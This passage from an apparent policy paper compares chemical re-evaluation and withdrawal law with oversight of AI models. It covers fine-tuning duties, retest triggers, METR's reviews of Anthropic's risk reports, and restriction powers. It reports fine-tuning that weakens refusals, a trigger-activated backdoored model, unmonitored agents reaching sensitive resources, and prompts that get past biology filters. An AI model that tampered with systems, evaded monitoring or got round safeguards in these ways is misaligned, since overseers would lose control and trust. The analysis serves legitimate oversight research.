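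At present, a business that fine-tunes a model would often have no duties as a model provider. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026. A business whose fine-tuning stays below the threshold does not normally count as such a provider. It may have other duties if it builds the model into a high-risk product, such as a hiring system, but those depend on how the product is used, not on how fine-tuning changed the model.

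### Testing the altered model

A capability test would measure the change directly. A modifier would compare the altered model with the original on a fixed set of tests, and would take on a developer's duties if the altered model were clearly more dangerous. Teichmann suggests a similar threshold, which takes account of how far the model's behaviour has changed or whether someone has repurposed it for a high-risk use.

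Testing every fine-tuned model would be expensive. The 29-run hacking test described earlier would cost about $12,000, 24 times as much as the fine-tune in the example. If a fine-tuning service trained 10,000 models a year, testing them all would cost $120 million. A cheap automated screen would make this manageable. It could check whether the altered model still refuses dangerous requests and whether it now gives hostile answers to ordinary questions. If the screen flagged 2% of the models and only those went on to the full test, the total would fall to $2.4 million plus the cost of screening.

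A screen would miss some dangerous models, such as Betley and colleagues' version that misbehaved only after a trigger. Modifiers who screen their own models could also choose easy questions, so someone else should write the test. To save more effort, the developer could borrow an idea from REACH and publish the kinds of fine-tuning it has already tested, such as training on customer-service conversations with all filters left on. A business that stayed within those conditions would not need to run its own test, but one that wanted to train a model on software exploits would have to ask the developer to cover that use or test the result itself.

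### Conditions on fine-tuning services and hosting sites

When a developer offers fine-tuning as a service, the customer sends training data and the developer or a cloud company trains the model on its own computers. The customer usually doesn't receive the weights. The European Commission says that control over the weights may matter in deciding who modified the model, so the developer may remain responsible.

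A company that runs a fine-tuning service is well placed to enforce conditions. It can check the training data for dangerous material, test the finished model, filter its inputs and outputs, and shut it down if it causes trouble. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, so the finished model should be tested as well as the data. These conditions would probably be the easiest to enforce, since a few large companies could apply them to many thousands of customers, but they would not cover models that people download and train themselves.

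Duties on hosting sites would cover some of those models. Under the guidelines, when a developer uploads a model to another company's repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository. A law could still give the repository its own duties, just as REACH requires distributors to pass information about uses up the supply chain. A site could require each uploader to name the original model and describe the training. It could also attach the original developer's warnings, run the automated screen, and restrict access to models that fail it.

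A hosting site can't inspect a model that nobody uploads, and a determined criminal can share files elsewhere. Strict duties might also push harmless projects towards sites that check nothing. Even so, a dangerous model that is hard to find reaches fewer people than one that appears in a popular site's search results. Researchers who study stripped-down models would need an exception with controlled access.

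### What developers and modifiers would have to tell each other

Each side has information that the other needs in order to judge an altered model:

| Subject | Developer to modifier | Modifier to developer |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Which kinds of training and use its tests covered | What it trained the model to do, and on what kind of data |
| Safeguards | Which safeguards fine-tuning tends to weaken | Whether the altered model still refuses dangerous requests |
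| Computation | How much the original training used | How much it added |
| Later discoveries | Dangerous capabilities found in the original model since release | Unexpected behaviour and incidents |

The AI Act already requires developers to document their models for businesses that build on them and to keep the documents up to date. It exempts open-source models without systemic risk. Teichmann observes that developers can also learn from logs of how a system behaves. But small modifiers have no general duty to send developers the information in the last column.

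Later discoveries are probably the most valuable part of the exchange. If researchers find that a model can break into defended networks, many of its fine-tuned versions probably can too. A developer that hosts the model can write to every customer who has fine-tuned it, but one that has published the weights does not know who has them and would have to rely on a public register of warnings. Sending too much information is also a risk. With chemicals, the instructions for spraying a solvent get lost among fifty exposure scenarios, and a 200-page model report could likewise hide what a modifier needs to know, which is what has changed and whether it affects its own version.

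Those who modify a model may have good reasons not to tell its developer how they did it. A hospital cannot freely send patient records to an AI company, and a software firm may compete with the developer whose model it modifies. REACH lets a user keep its use secret from its supplier if it writes its own safety report and notifies ECHA, and the reports that ECHA counted mention confidentiality 44 times. An AI law could similarly let a modifier withhold its training data from the developer if it tested the modified model and sent the results to the regulator.

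*To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* (Engler 2022) goes much further and proposes requiring developers who sell models for uses such as hiring and medicine to hand over the model itself, along with its documentation. Their customers could then test it as much as they liked and would bear full responsibility for the results. This would help a hospital that needs to know how a model handles unusual cases. But it would be a bad rule for dangerous capabilities, because every transfer creates another copy that someone can steal or strip of its safeguards. Engler conceded that the proposal would probably make misuse "mildly worse".

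### Why licence terms are hard to enforce

Developers of open-weight models can attach licence terms that forbid uses such as cyberattacks, much as a chemical supplier can advise against a use. Under REACH, though, a business that ignores the supplier's advice must by law assess the risk and notify ECHA, and an inspector can penalise it for failing to do so. When someone breaks a model licence, it is normally up to the developer to enforce it.

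To enforce its license terms, a developer first has to find out that someone has broken them. It receives no record of what people do with downloaded weights, and the person who breaks the terms may be anonymous or live in a country whose courts will not help. The developer then needs a legal claim. Whether copyright protects a model's weights is unsettled, and a contract claim requires proof that the user accepted the terms. A developer that gave the model away may also struggle to show that it lost any money. Even if it wins, the user may still have a working copy, and so may everyone who received one from that user.

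Licence terms can also disappear as people pass a model on. The European Commission says that a licence counts as free and open-source under the AI Act only if recipients can generally share altered versions under different terms, including closed commercial ones. It permits proportionate safety restrictions and lets a licence require later versions to carry comparable terms. If a developer leaves out that requirement, its ban on cyberattacks may bind only the first person to download the model.

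Licences are still useful against identifiable businesses with something to lose. A bank's lawyers will read the terms, and a hosting site can cite them when it removes a model. A statute could also make it an offence to share an altered model without the original's safety conditions, or to remove safeguards for a listed purpose without testing the result. The regulator could then act without waiting for the developer to sue, though it would have as much trouble as the developer would in finding someone who trained the model in private.

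## When an approved product must be evaluated again

Notices and reports reach a regulator only when someone has changed a product or learned something worrying about it. Chemical laws therefore also contain re-evaluation triggers, which require someone to assess an approved product again. A trigger may be a date, an event such as a new study, or a measurement such as the tonnage a company sells.

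| Procedure | What triggers it | Who supplies the data | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| US pesticide review (FIFRA) | 15 years since the last review | The companies that hold registrations | The companies, through studies and annual fees, and taxpayers |
| EU pesticide renewal | The approval is about to expire | The company that wants the renewal | That company, including the national authority's fees |
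| EU early review of a pesticide | New scientific knowledge | The Commission and national authorities, and the producer on request | Mainly public authorities, and the producer for its own studies |
| REACH substance evaluation | Concern about hazard, exposure and tonnage | The companies that registered the substance | The companies for tests, public authorities for the assessment |
| TSCA risk evaluation | EPA ranks the chemical as high priority | EPA, from existing data and any tests it orders | Manufacturers, who share a fee that EPA set at about $4.3 million in 2024, and taxpayers |

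In all five procedures, companies can normally keep selling the product while officials review it. The laws differ more in what happens when time runs out.

### Dates, events and measurements in chemical law

FIFRA sets deadlines for re-evaluation. Since a 2007 amendment, EPA has had to review every registered pesticide at least once every 15 years (EPA, 2023). For each review, EPA opens a public file, drafts a risk assessment, proposes a decision and takes comments. Early on, it often meets with the companies to sort out unclear labels and missing studies, which lets it narrow the review. It can order a company to produce a study and suspend the registration if the company does not. The annual fees that companies pay on products already on sale mainly fund these reviews of older chemicals (EPA, 2026).

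The first round of reviews on fixed dates covered 726 cases, each dealing with one pesticide or a group of related ones, and EPA cancelled some or all uses in 120 of them. Among the cases it had decided, it imposed new precautions on 70% of conventional pesticides and 51% of antimicrobial ones. All these products had passed an earlier review, and their makers had been required to report harmful effects throughout. Companies also drop uses for commercial reasons, so some of the cancellations may have had little to do with danger. Even so, waiting for reports would evidently have left many outdated labels in place.

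The European Union re-evaluates pesticides both on a schedule and in response to new evidence. It approves the active substance in a pesticide for up to 10 years at first and usually renews it for up to 15. A company that wants a renewal must apply three years before the approval expires and update the evidence. The Commission can also reopen an approval at any time because of new knowledge. It did so in 2012, when new studies of bees led it to re-examine three neonicotinoid insecticides whose approvals still had years left.

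Under REACH, a company must supply more data once it makes or imports 10, 100 or 1,000 tonnes of a substance a year. The European Chemicals Agency and national authorities choose substances for evaluation based on hazard, exposure and total tonnage. One national authority then has 12 months to examine each substance and draft any request for further tests, which can go beyond the standard set. The evaluation's conclusions may lead to a restriction but do not impose one themselves.

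TSCA sets no fixed schedule for reevaluating industrial chemicals. EPA takes 9 to 12 months to rank a chemical as high or low priority. A high ranking starts a risk evaluation that should take no more than three and a half years, though EPA has often missed that limit. EPA can change a chemical from low to high priority if new information justifies it. The law requires at least 20 evaluations to be under way at any time, but tens of thousands of chemicals are in commerce, so some may never be evaluated.

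### Who gains when a review is late

Suppose a pesticide earns its maker €2 million a month, and officials are six months late with a review. If the approval continues by default, the company earns €12 million during the delay, so it has a reason to deliver its studies slowly and dispute every draft. If the approval lapses instead, the company loses that income and will want to deliver a complete file early.

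The weedkiller glyphosate has been through both systems, and farmers in the EU and the United States could buy it the whole time. Its first EU approval was due to end in June 2012, but the Commission repeatedly extended it, eventually to December 2017. The EU then renewed it for five years, extended it by another year because the assessment was late, and in 2023 renewed it until 2033. In the United States, EPA opened its review in 2009 and issued an interim decision in 2020. A federal court struck down the part on human health in 2022, and EPA withdrew the rest.

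The default affected the bargaining. The EU approval would have ended unless officials adopted a new legal act each time, and in 2016 and 2017 member states repeatedly failed to produce the majority needed to renew it. Opponents were therefore able to win a shorter renewal. The Commission first proposed 15 years and ended with five. In the United States, sales could continue without any official action, so critics had to go to court to get a decision reopened. When they won, the product stayed on sale under its existing labels.

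The European default is also weaker than it looks. The Commission must extend an approval if the review is late for reasons beyond the company's control, which removes much of the company's risk. In February 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission cannot grant these extensions routinely and must check whether the company contributed to the delay. That December the Commission proposed giving most active substances approvals with no expiry date and re-examining only selected ones. This would free officials from reviewing substances that nobody worries about, but it would also remove the set time when a company has to prove its case.

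US pesticide reviews suggest why that moment matters. EPA was supposed to finish the first round by October 2022, but Congress gave it another four years. The causes EPA listed for the delay included late data from companies, the pandemic, lawsuits, a shortage of resources and the complexity of the science. This doesn't show that companies stalled deliberately, but those that sent their data late kept selling in the meantime. When the 2022 deadline passed, EPA confirmed that pesticides with unfinished reviews could stay on the market. Sachs, Szmuszkovicz and Johnson noted in *EPA Addresses Status Of FIFRA Registration Review Work* that this was consistent with the statute.

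The new deadline, 1 October 2026, took no pesticide off sale by itself either. EPA was still issuing decisions in the week before it. *EPA Announces the Availability of the Final 4-CPA Registration Review Decision* (Aidala, 2026) reports that on 28 September EPA finished reviewing 4-CPA, which growers use to restrict root growth in sprouting mung beans, and found no risks from it. The glyphosate review was further behind. On 22 September, EPA's *Agriculture News and Alerts* (2026) announced an agreement with the US health department to strengthen that review, which suggests that EPA was not about to complete it.

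EPA is unlikely to have completed the whole round on time. By April 2023 it had issued interim or final decisions for all but 144 of the 726 older cases, but final decisions for only 20% of a slightly larger group of 789. To issue the remaining 630 or so final decisions by October 2026, it would have needed to issue about 180 a year, which is more than it had issued in total since the programme began. The interim decisions are still useful because EPA can use them to change labels before it finishes its work on endangered species.

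### What AI developers have to re-evaluate now

The EU's Code of Practice uses all three kinds of trigger. A developer that signs it must reassess its safety framework at least once a year. For its most capable models on the market, it must also send the AI Office an updated report every six months. Between those dates, it must run lighter tests at points it chooses, which it may define by elapsed time, computation, user access or the tools attached to the model.

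The Code also gives examples of events that call for an earlier update:

- further training, new tools or more computation per answer materially change what the model can do
- people use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways
- a serious incident or a near miss involves the model or a similar one
- evaluation methods improve, or something else suggests that the earlier assessment was wrong

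If the developer plans a change, it must update the report before making it. If someone else makes a discovery, the developer has the "reasonable" period already described to update the report, and customers can normally keep using the model in the meantime, as under FIFRA. The developer supplies the data and pays for it.

A developer can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities have not changed since the last report. That exemption makes sense for a chemical whose properties laboratories know well, but an AI developer can establish that capabilities are unchanged only by testing the model with current methods. This leaves a loophole, because a developer that hasn't tested may sincerely believe that nothing has changed. The exemption should apply only after a new test.

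Companies' early safety policies set numerical intervals for testing, mostly for models in development. They used "effective" computation, which counts both the computation spent on training and gains in efficiency. OpenAI's 2023 draft called for tests at least every time effective computation doubled during training. Google DeepMind aimed in 2024 to test at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's 2024 policy used a fourfold increase, or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The six-month rule came close to requiring new tests when elicitation improved, though it measured progress in months. OpenAI has since replaced its figure with a general promise to reassess, and Anthropic now relies on the Risk Reports it publishes every three to six months.

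The risk estimates in those reports do change. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate from "very low" to "low" for the risk that a model with access to an organisation's systems would tamper with them. It attributed the change to the recent cybersecurity incidents, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). A fixed date also makes a company write about things it might prefer not to discuss. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, notes that the August edition covers, among other things, training on misaligned behaviour during a production run and a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources.

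### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

When a company re-evaluates its own product, the evaluation is not independent. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has externally reviewed several of Anthropic's Risk Reports. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which METR published on 20 October, examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that nobody had given them.

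In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that monitoring would probably limit the harm from less serious misalignment. The company also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing. After the company commented, METR changed some wording and clarified some points but kept all its conclusions.

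METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

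An approval based on a model's limited capability needs frequent re-evaluation because capability keeps rising. If METR is right, a model that is safe because it cannot do much harm may become unsafe after an advance in agent software, even if its alignment training has not changed. An approval based on well-tested safeguards would stay valid longer.

The reviewers could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but they could not use the underlying records to check whether the report described that evidence correctly, or test the monitoring themselves. This limit matters because METR (2026) had reported in May, in an earlier review, that Anthropic's February report counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR found the evidence in the February report inadequate and accepted its conclusion only because of information that had emerged since the model's release,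 including METR's own tests.

Anthropic has since given outside evaluators more access. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published five days before the October review, announced that a METR team was getting access like an employee's and would publish its findings. The first results appeared on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had reported in August that its threshold of a doubled pace of AI progress had not yet been reached.

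When reviewers got more access, the public saw less of their evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in more than one way. The public could read everything in the October review, but the reviewers had seen little. In November it got the conclusions of reviewers who had seen a lot but could not show it. A government inspector would face the same secrecy, but could at least pass the full file to a court or a second expert.

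Outside review is also slow. METR's October verdict covered the models as they stood in mid-July and appeared 97 days later, a longer gap than the shortest interval between Anthropic's reports. The developer should therefore act on its own retest without waiting for an outside review, and the outside reviewer should check afterwards whether it acted correctly.

### Which triggers suit AI models

Elapsed time is the only trigger for retesting that doesn't depend on somebody noticing something. How often the developer should retest depends on how good the test is. Suppose a capability becomes possible to elicit at a random moment, the developer retests every T months, and each test finds the capability with probability q. The average delay before discovery is then T × (1/q − ½) months.

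| Interval | Chance that each test finds it | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15 years, as under FIFRA | 100% | 7.5 years |
| 6 months | 50% | 9 months |
| 3 months | 50% | 4.5 months |
| 6 months | 90% | 3.7 months |

In this calculation, a much better test every six months beats a mediocre one every three. The advantage is probably larger in practice, because each test in the formula is an independent chance to find a problem, whereas a developer that repeats an outdated test will tend to miss the same thing again. Testing every six months, with a duty to use current methods, seems a reasonable start for the most capable models. The regulator could allow longer intervals for old models that few people use.

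**A jump in elicitation methods** is probably the most useful trigger for catching dangers that were in the weights all along, but it is hard to tell when a jump has happened. A government tester such as AISI could measure this by keeping a few older models and testing them again whenever a promising method appears. If a new method raised an unchanged model's success rate on a hacking test from 10% to 30%, for example, every developer of a comparable model would have to retest with it. No developer would first have to decide whether its own model had a problem.

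Anyone who connects a model to a laboratory robot or a power grid should assess that connection beforehand, but they don't need to repeat every test of the model.

When a model gains many more users, its developer should have to re-examine its filters and monitoring, because rare failures will happen more often. The developer need not repeat its tests of hacking ability, since more users do not make the model more skilled. If a filter fails to stop a dangerous request once in every ten million requests, a service that handles a million requests a day will have one such failure every ten days on average. At 100 million requests a day, it will have ten a day. REACH similarly requires more data on chemicals at higher tonnages. The AI Act already considers how widely a model is used when determining whether it poses systemic risk, and presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once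 it has 10,000 registered business users there.

**A rival's discovery.** This trigger has already prompted one review without a law requiring it. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the search, which began with a scan of about 141,000 records of tests in which a model might have had internet access. In August, while assembling records to share with METR, staff found a set that the scan had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. They then widened the search to about 481 million records, of which a first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review, and found no other case as serious.

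A rival's discovery is a good trigger for re-evaluation because the developer then knows exactly what to look for. But Anthropic's first search was too narrow, and preparing for an outside check exposed the gap, so a law should require developers to show how widely they looked. Publishing the full details of a new attack would help criminals, so the company that made the discovery could instead give its test to the regulator, which would pass it privately to developers of comparable models. Those developers will sometimes argue that their models are not comparable, and the easiest answer is to require the test anyway, since running it often takes less work than arguing about it.

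Measurements of danger are the least dependable trigger for a new evaluation. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the capabilities that matter for automating AI research are also getting harder to measure. METR and Anthropic could not agree on whether the July models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. A developer that must act only once a score passes a threshold has a reason to interpret the score in its own favor. Dates and outside events are cruder triggers, but it is harder to dispute whether they have occurred.

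Another question is whether to review individual models or whole companies. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) found periodic assessment of a whole company more promising than assessing one model at its public release. This approach suits a developer with a dozen models that share weaknesses and safeguards. It would also cover older models that nobody is preparing to launch. However, individual models can receive little scrutiny in a company-wide review, so the hacking retest should still report each model's name and score.

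If a retest is late, a partial lapse would suit AI better than either of the pesticide defaults in full. Closing an entire model because of a missed date would punish customers who use it to write letters, and regulators would soon grant extensions as readily as the Commission did. Letting everything continue would reward the developer for delay. Under a partial lapse, if the developer missed its deadline, unvetted customers would lose access to the listed dangerous capabilities, as far as filters can block them, until the developer delivered the results. If the regulator was late and the results gave no cause for concern, access would continue unchanged.

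### One model over twelve months: an invented example

Suppose a law requires a full retest every six months and a targeted retest within 14 days of a listed event. A developer hosts a model and releases it after it fails all 29 runs of a hacking test. Everything in the table is invented.

| Month | What happens | Trigger | What the law requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | A water company wants the model to control its pumps | New connection | The water company assesses the connection first; other customers notice nothing |
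| 3 | Daily requests reach ten times the number at release | Rise in users | The developer rechecks its filters and monitoring |
| 5 | A rival finds that new agent software lets a similar model break into defended networks | Rival's discovery | The developer runs the same test, and the model succeeds in 5 of 29 runs; it files a notice and limits intrusion work to vetted customers |
| 6 | Half a year has passed | Date | The developer retests biology and other fields and finds nothing new; the limit on hacking stays |
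| 7 | The developer has an update that improves programming | Altered product | It tests the update before release; the model succeeds in 9 of 29 runs, so the limit stays |
| 8 | A few users privately find a prompt that gets past the biology filters | None | Nothing, because nobody reports it |
| 12 | A year has passed | Date | The developer retests with current prompting methods, finds the weakness and repairs the filters |

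If a yearly retest had been the only trigger, anyone could have used the model's hacking skill for more than six months after the rival's discovery. Event triggers alone might have let the biology prompt circulate indefinitely. Half-yearly tests would have caught the hacking skill only about two weeks later than the event trigger did, but that would have been luck, because a discovery in month 7 would have come five months before the next scheduled test.

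The hacking retests in months 5, 7 and 12 would cost about $36,000 at the price estimated earlier. The biology tests and the staff would cost far more, but still little compared with the income from a model with that many users. A small developer could find these costs harder to afford, so a regulator might reasonably ask it for only the targeted tests until its model became popular.

The prompt that worked from month 8 to month 12 is the most worrying entry in the table. Quarterly retests might have found it in month 9, and rewarding outsiders for reporting such prompts might have brought it to light sooner. If the developer had published the weights, it could have done little more than warn people in months 5, 7 and 12.

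## Restriction, suspension and withdrawal

A re-evaluation that finds a danger does little good unless somebody can restrict the product or take it off the market. The table lists several powers that chemical laws give authorities to do this, roughly from mild to severe.

| Power | What the authority must find | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| New conditions for a pesticide (FIFRA) | The risks outweigh the benefits unless the company changes the label or drops some uses | Let sales continue on the new terms |
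| Section 6 rule (TSCA) | The chemical presents an unreasonable risk | Anything from a warning to a complete ban |
| Restriction (REACH) | There is an unacceptable risk that needs action across the EU | Limit or ban the substance for everyone |
| Cancellation (FIFRA) | The risks outweigh the benefits | End the registration, after a hearing if the company wants one |
| Suspension (FIFRA) | Serious harm is substantially likely while the cancellation hearing runs | Stop sale and use in the meantime |
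| Emergency suspension (FIFRA) | Serious harm is substantially likely even in the few months a suspension hearing takes | Stop sale and use at once, before any hearing |

The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 2605*, which contains section 6 of TSCA, lets EPA require warnings or records, cap production, ban one use, ban only concentrations above a set level, or control disposal. EPA can also make manufacturers warn the people who hold a chemical, and replace it or buy it back.

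An emergency suspension requires a more urgent danger than a cancellation, but less complete evidence. EPA compares it to the temporary order a court can issue before it has fully heard the arguments. The suspension expires by law unless EPA gives notice within 90 days that it intends to cancel the pesticide, so that officials cannot leave a provisional decision in place indefinitely.

### Asbestos and decaBDE

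EPA began preparing a ban on asbestos, a mineral fibre that causes lung cancer, in 1979. It had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and in 1989 it issued a rule that would phase out almost all asbestos products in three stages. In 1991 the Fifth Circuit, the court that later ruled for Inhance, struck down most of the rule.

At that time, TSCA required EPA to choose the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. Judge Smith (1991), in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, found that EPA had calculated the effects of only two situations, no further regulation and no asbestos production. EPA had rejected warning labels and tighter workplace controls without working out how many lives they would save or at what cost. The court wanted EPA to begin with the mildest option and justify a ban by showing that no milder measure would protect people adequately.

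The figures for individual products also hurt EPA's case. EPA expected the whole rule to save 148 or 202 lives, depending on whether it discounted future benefits, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million a life. But the ban on asbestos pipe would save about three lives at $43 million to $76 million each. EPA replied that the ban would save more people after 2000. Although asbestos diseases often take decades to appear, EPA had counted benefits for only 13 years, and the court would not let it rely so heavily on benefits it had chosen not to calculate.

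The judges' point about the pipe was fair, but a duty to rule out every milder option gives companies an argument in almost any case, because someone can always propose another option. According to Rothschild (2024), EPA never again tried to use its TSCA power to ban a chemical under the old law. In 2016 Congress removed the words "least burdensome" from the law. EPA now decides whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost. If it is, EPA must restrict the chemical "to the extent necessary" to remove that risk, though it still considers costs when it chooses among restrictions. In 2024 it banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Beveridge & Diamond report that the Fifth Circuit heard a challenge to that ban on 1 June 2026.

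The Yurok Tribe and several environmental and consumer groups sued EPA over its rules on decaBDE, a flame retardant found in electronics, appliances and vehicle parts. In 2016 Congress told EPA to act quickly on certain toxic chemicals that persist in the environment and build up in living things. EPA must reduce exposure to them "to the extent practicable" and need not evaluate their risks first. Its rules of 2021 and 2024 banned making and selling decaBDE, with later deadlines for some industries. They did not restrict most recycling of plastic that contains decaBDE, disposal of that plastic, many wastewater discharges, or the use of contaminated sewage sludge as fertiliser.

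The Ninth Circuit ruled for the challengers on 13 May 2026. In *Alaska Community Action on Toxics v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, Judge Gould (2026) wrote that low exposure could help EPA choose a restriction for this class of chemical but could not justify having no restriction. EPA had also said that testing recycled plastic would cost too much, but neither of the two studies it relied on gave a cost for decaBDE, and one concerned lead and plastic softeners in children's products. EPA had not addressed evidence of a scanning method that costs a tenth as much. It also had not considered limits on the most contaminated waste, such as scrapped cars and electronics, because it had assessed only a complete ban on recycling.

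EPA lost both cases partly because it had not examined intermediate measures before banning asbestos in 1989 or before leaving recycling almost unregulated in its decaBDE rules. A regulator should expect the same challenge whether it restricts an AI model or decides not to. It would need a record of what it expected from each intermediate measure, such as a filter or vetted access.

The Ninth Circuit left the 2024 rule in force, as both sides had asked, because cancelling it would have ended the protections it contained. The court did not order EPA to restrict decaBDE further or set a deadline. EPA may instead give better reasons for the gaps.

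### DCPA: eleven years of evidence, eleven weeks of action

Farmers used the weedkiller DCPA, sold as Dacthal, mainly on broccoli, cabbage and onions. In 2013 EPA ordered DCPA's only manufacturer, AMVAC, to submit more than 20 studies, including one on thyroid development that was due in January 2016. According to EPA (2024), AMVAC delivered that study in August 2022, four months after the agency began proceedings to suspend the product over the missing data.

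In the study, rat fetuses had disturbed thyroid hormones when their mothers received 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight per day. The mothers showed no harmful thyroid effects at ten times that dose. In people, such hormone changes before birth can permanently impair brain development. EPA estimated that some people who handled DCPA were absorbing up to 2.42 milligrams per kilogram. Under the product labels, workers had to stay out of a treated field for 12 hours, but EPA found that for many crops and tasks the field stayed unsafe for 25 days or more.

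EPA published its assessment in May 2023 and spent about a year discussing precautions with AMVAC. On 6 August 2024 it suspended every DCPA product, its first emergency suspension in almost 40 years. It estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that a cancellation hearing would take at least 18 months. Even a suspension hearing would take three or four months, and growers used DCPA on some crops all year round, so pregnant women would have remained exposed in the meantime. EPA also made a rough comparison of risks and benefits, and found that DCPA was very useful to growers of bok choy and green onions, who had few other weedkillers, but much less useful to most other growers.

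AMVAC had already promised in April 2024 to stop selling DCPA until EPA approved new labels. EPA considered this insufficient because the agency could not enforce the promise, AMVAC could resume sales at any time, and growers still had the product. A regulator likewise cannot enforce an AI developer's voluntary limits on a model, and the developer can lift them at any time.

Thirteen days after the order, AMVAC asked EPA to cancel its remaining products, and EPA issued the final cancellation in October, eleven weeks after the suspension. A manufacturer could have drawn out the hearings, but DCPA would normally have stayed off the market during them, so the suspension removed most of the benefit of delay. EPA could have removed that benefit much sooner if the law had automatically suspended any pesticide whose maker was years late with a study. The Sierra Club's *EPA Issues Rare Emergency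 Ban on Weed-Killing Pesticide* cites the Pesticide Action Network's count of nearly three decades of exposure after EPA first knew of the potential for harm.

### What happens to existing stocks

A ban on new sales does not deal with stock that people have already bought. Authorities often let them sell it or use it up. The 1989 asbestos rule, for instance, gave companies an extra year at each stage to sell their stock. Such allowances spare people who bought in good faith and avoid a disposal problem. They may be acceptable if the danger is moderate, because a chemical stock shrinks as people use it.

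EPA was stricter with DCPA. It banned use as well as sale and allowed people to move the product only to return it to AMVAC, which paid distributors, shops and growers for unopened containers. Growers who still have losses can claim the product's market value from the government, though EPA does not cover lost crops or transport. EPA may test part-used containers to check their contents. These payments gave growers a reason to return the weedkiller. The quantities were also manageable. EPA's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Current Status of Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate* gives average use as about 84,000 pounds a year, mostly in California.

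A hosted AI model has no comparable stock, because the developer can close access for everyone at once. But users keep what the model has already given them. If it has written working attack code or found flaws in a bank's software, the developer may need to warn the people at risk even after shutting the model down.

### Banning a chemical and getting its cousin

When authorities ban a chemical, companies often replace it with a close relative that does the same job and has had less testing. DuPont, for example, replaced PFOA with GenX, which then turned up in North Carolina's drinking water. In 1991, Judge Smith criticised EPA for refusing to consider the dangers of asbestos substitutes, some of which were known carcinogens.

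A group restriction is meant to prevent this by covering all the related chemicals together. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) counts about 10,000 PFAS, of which companies make and use more than 1,400. Reviewing those 1,400 in batches of ten, at five years per batch, would take an authority 700 years. The EU's proposed restriction instead defines PFAS broadly as molecules with at least one fully fluorinated carbon atom, so a company cannot escape it by making the carbon chain one atom longer.

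The EU's proposed PFAS restriction is well advanced but not yet law. Authorities in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden submitted the proposal in January 2023, according to Arnold & Porter's *ECHA Committees Advance Broad PFAS Restriction Under REACH* (2026). Linklaters' *EU universal PFAS restriction process enters its decisive phase* reports that ECHA's risk committee confirmed in March 2026 that PFAS warrant a restriction as a group. ECHA's committee on costs and benefits adopted its final opinion on 19 November, almost five and a half years after the formal process began, according to Blue Frog Scientific's *Universal PFAS Restriction*. The Commission will base its proposal to amend REACH's list of restrictions on the two opinions, according to White & Case's *Europe’s PFAS restriction proposal is moving forward*. Boursorama's *Polluants éternels* (2026) says the EU plans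 to adopt the legislation in early 2027.

The drawback of group rules is that they cover members that may be much less dangerous than the worst ones, as well as uses that are hard to replace. The debate then moves from toxicity to exemptions. In June, slides from ECHA (2026) listed eight sectors, including military equipment, explosives and some medical applications, that its committees had taken into account but not evaluated in detail. Narrower groups are easier to agree on. The EU has just added a family of PFAS with chains of 9 to 21 carbon atoms, thirteen lengths in all, to its list of persistent pollutants, according to Générations Futures' *les PFCA à chaîne longue (C9 à C21) classés polluants organiques persistants* (2026). Compliance still has to be checked, however, and the auditors found that a third of EU countries carry out no checks on the PFAS restrictions in chemical law.

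AI models also have close variants. An order that named only GPT-6 Astra would not cover GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke into AISI's test network faster and more cheaply. The US controls of June 2026 covered Mythos 5 as well as Fable 5, which closed the most obvious way around them. A general rule could cover every model derived from the restricted one, but fine-tuned versions of the same model can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. It would be better to cover every model that passes the same capability test, including those made by rival developers. Without such a rule, customers who lose a hosted model may switch to an open-weight one with no filters.

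### What a developer can change in a hosted model

The developer of a hosted model can change it, or what surrounds it, without touching anything the customer owns.

New filters disrupt customers least. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people, after it had produced historically absurd images such as racially diverse Nazi-era German soldiers, but kept the rest of the service running. A filter is less dependable against someone trying to get past it, as Amazon's researchers did with Fable 5. A stricter filter also blocks more harmless work.

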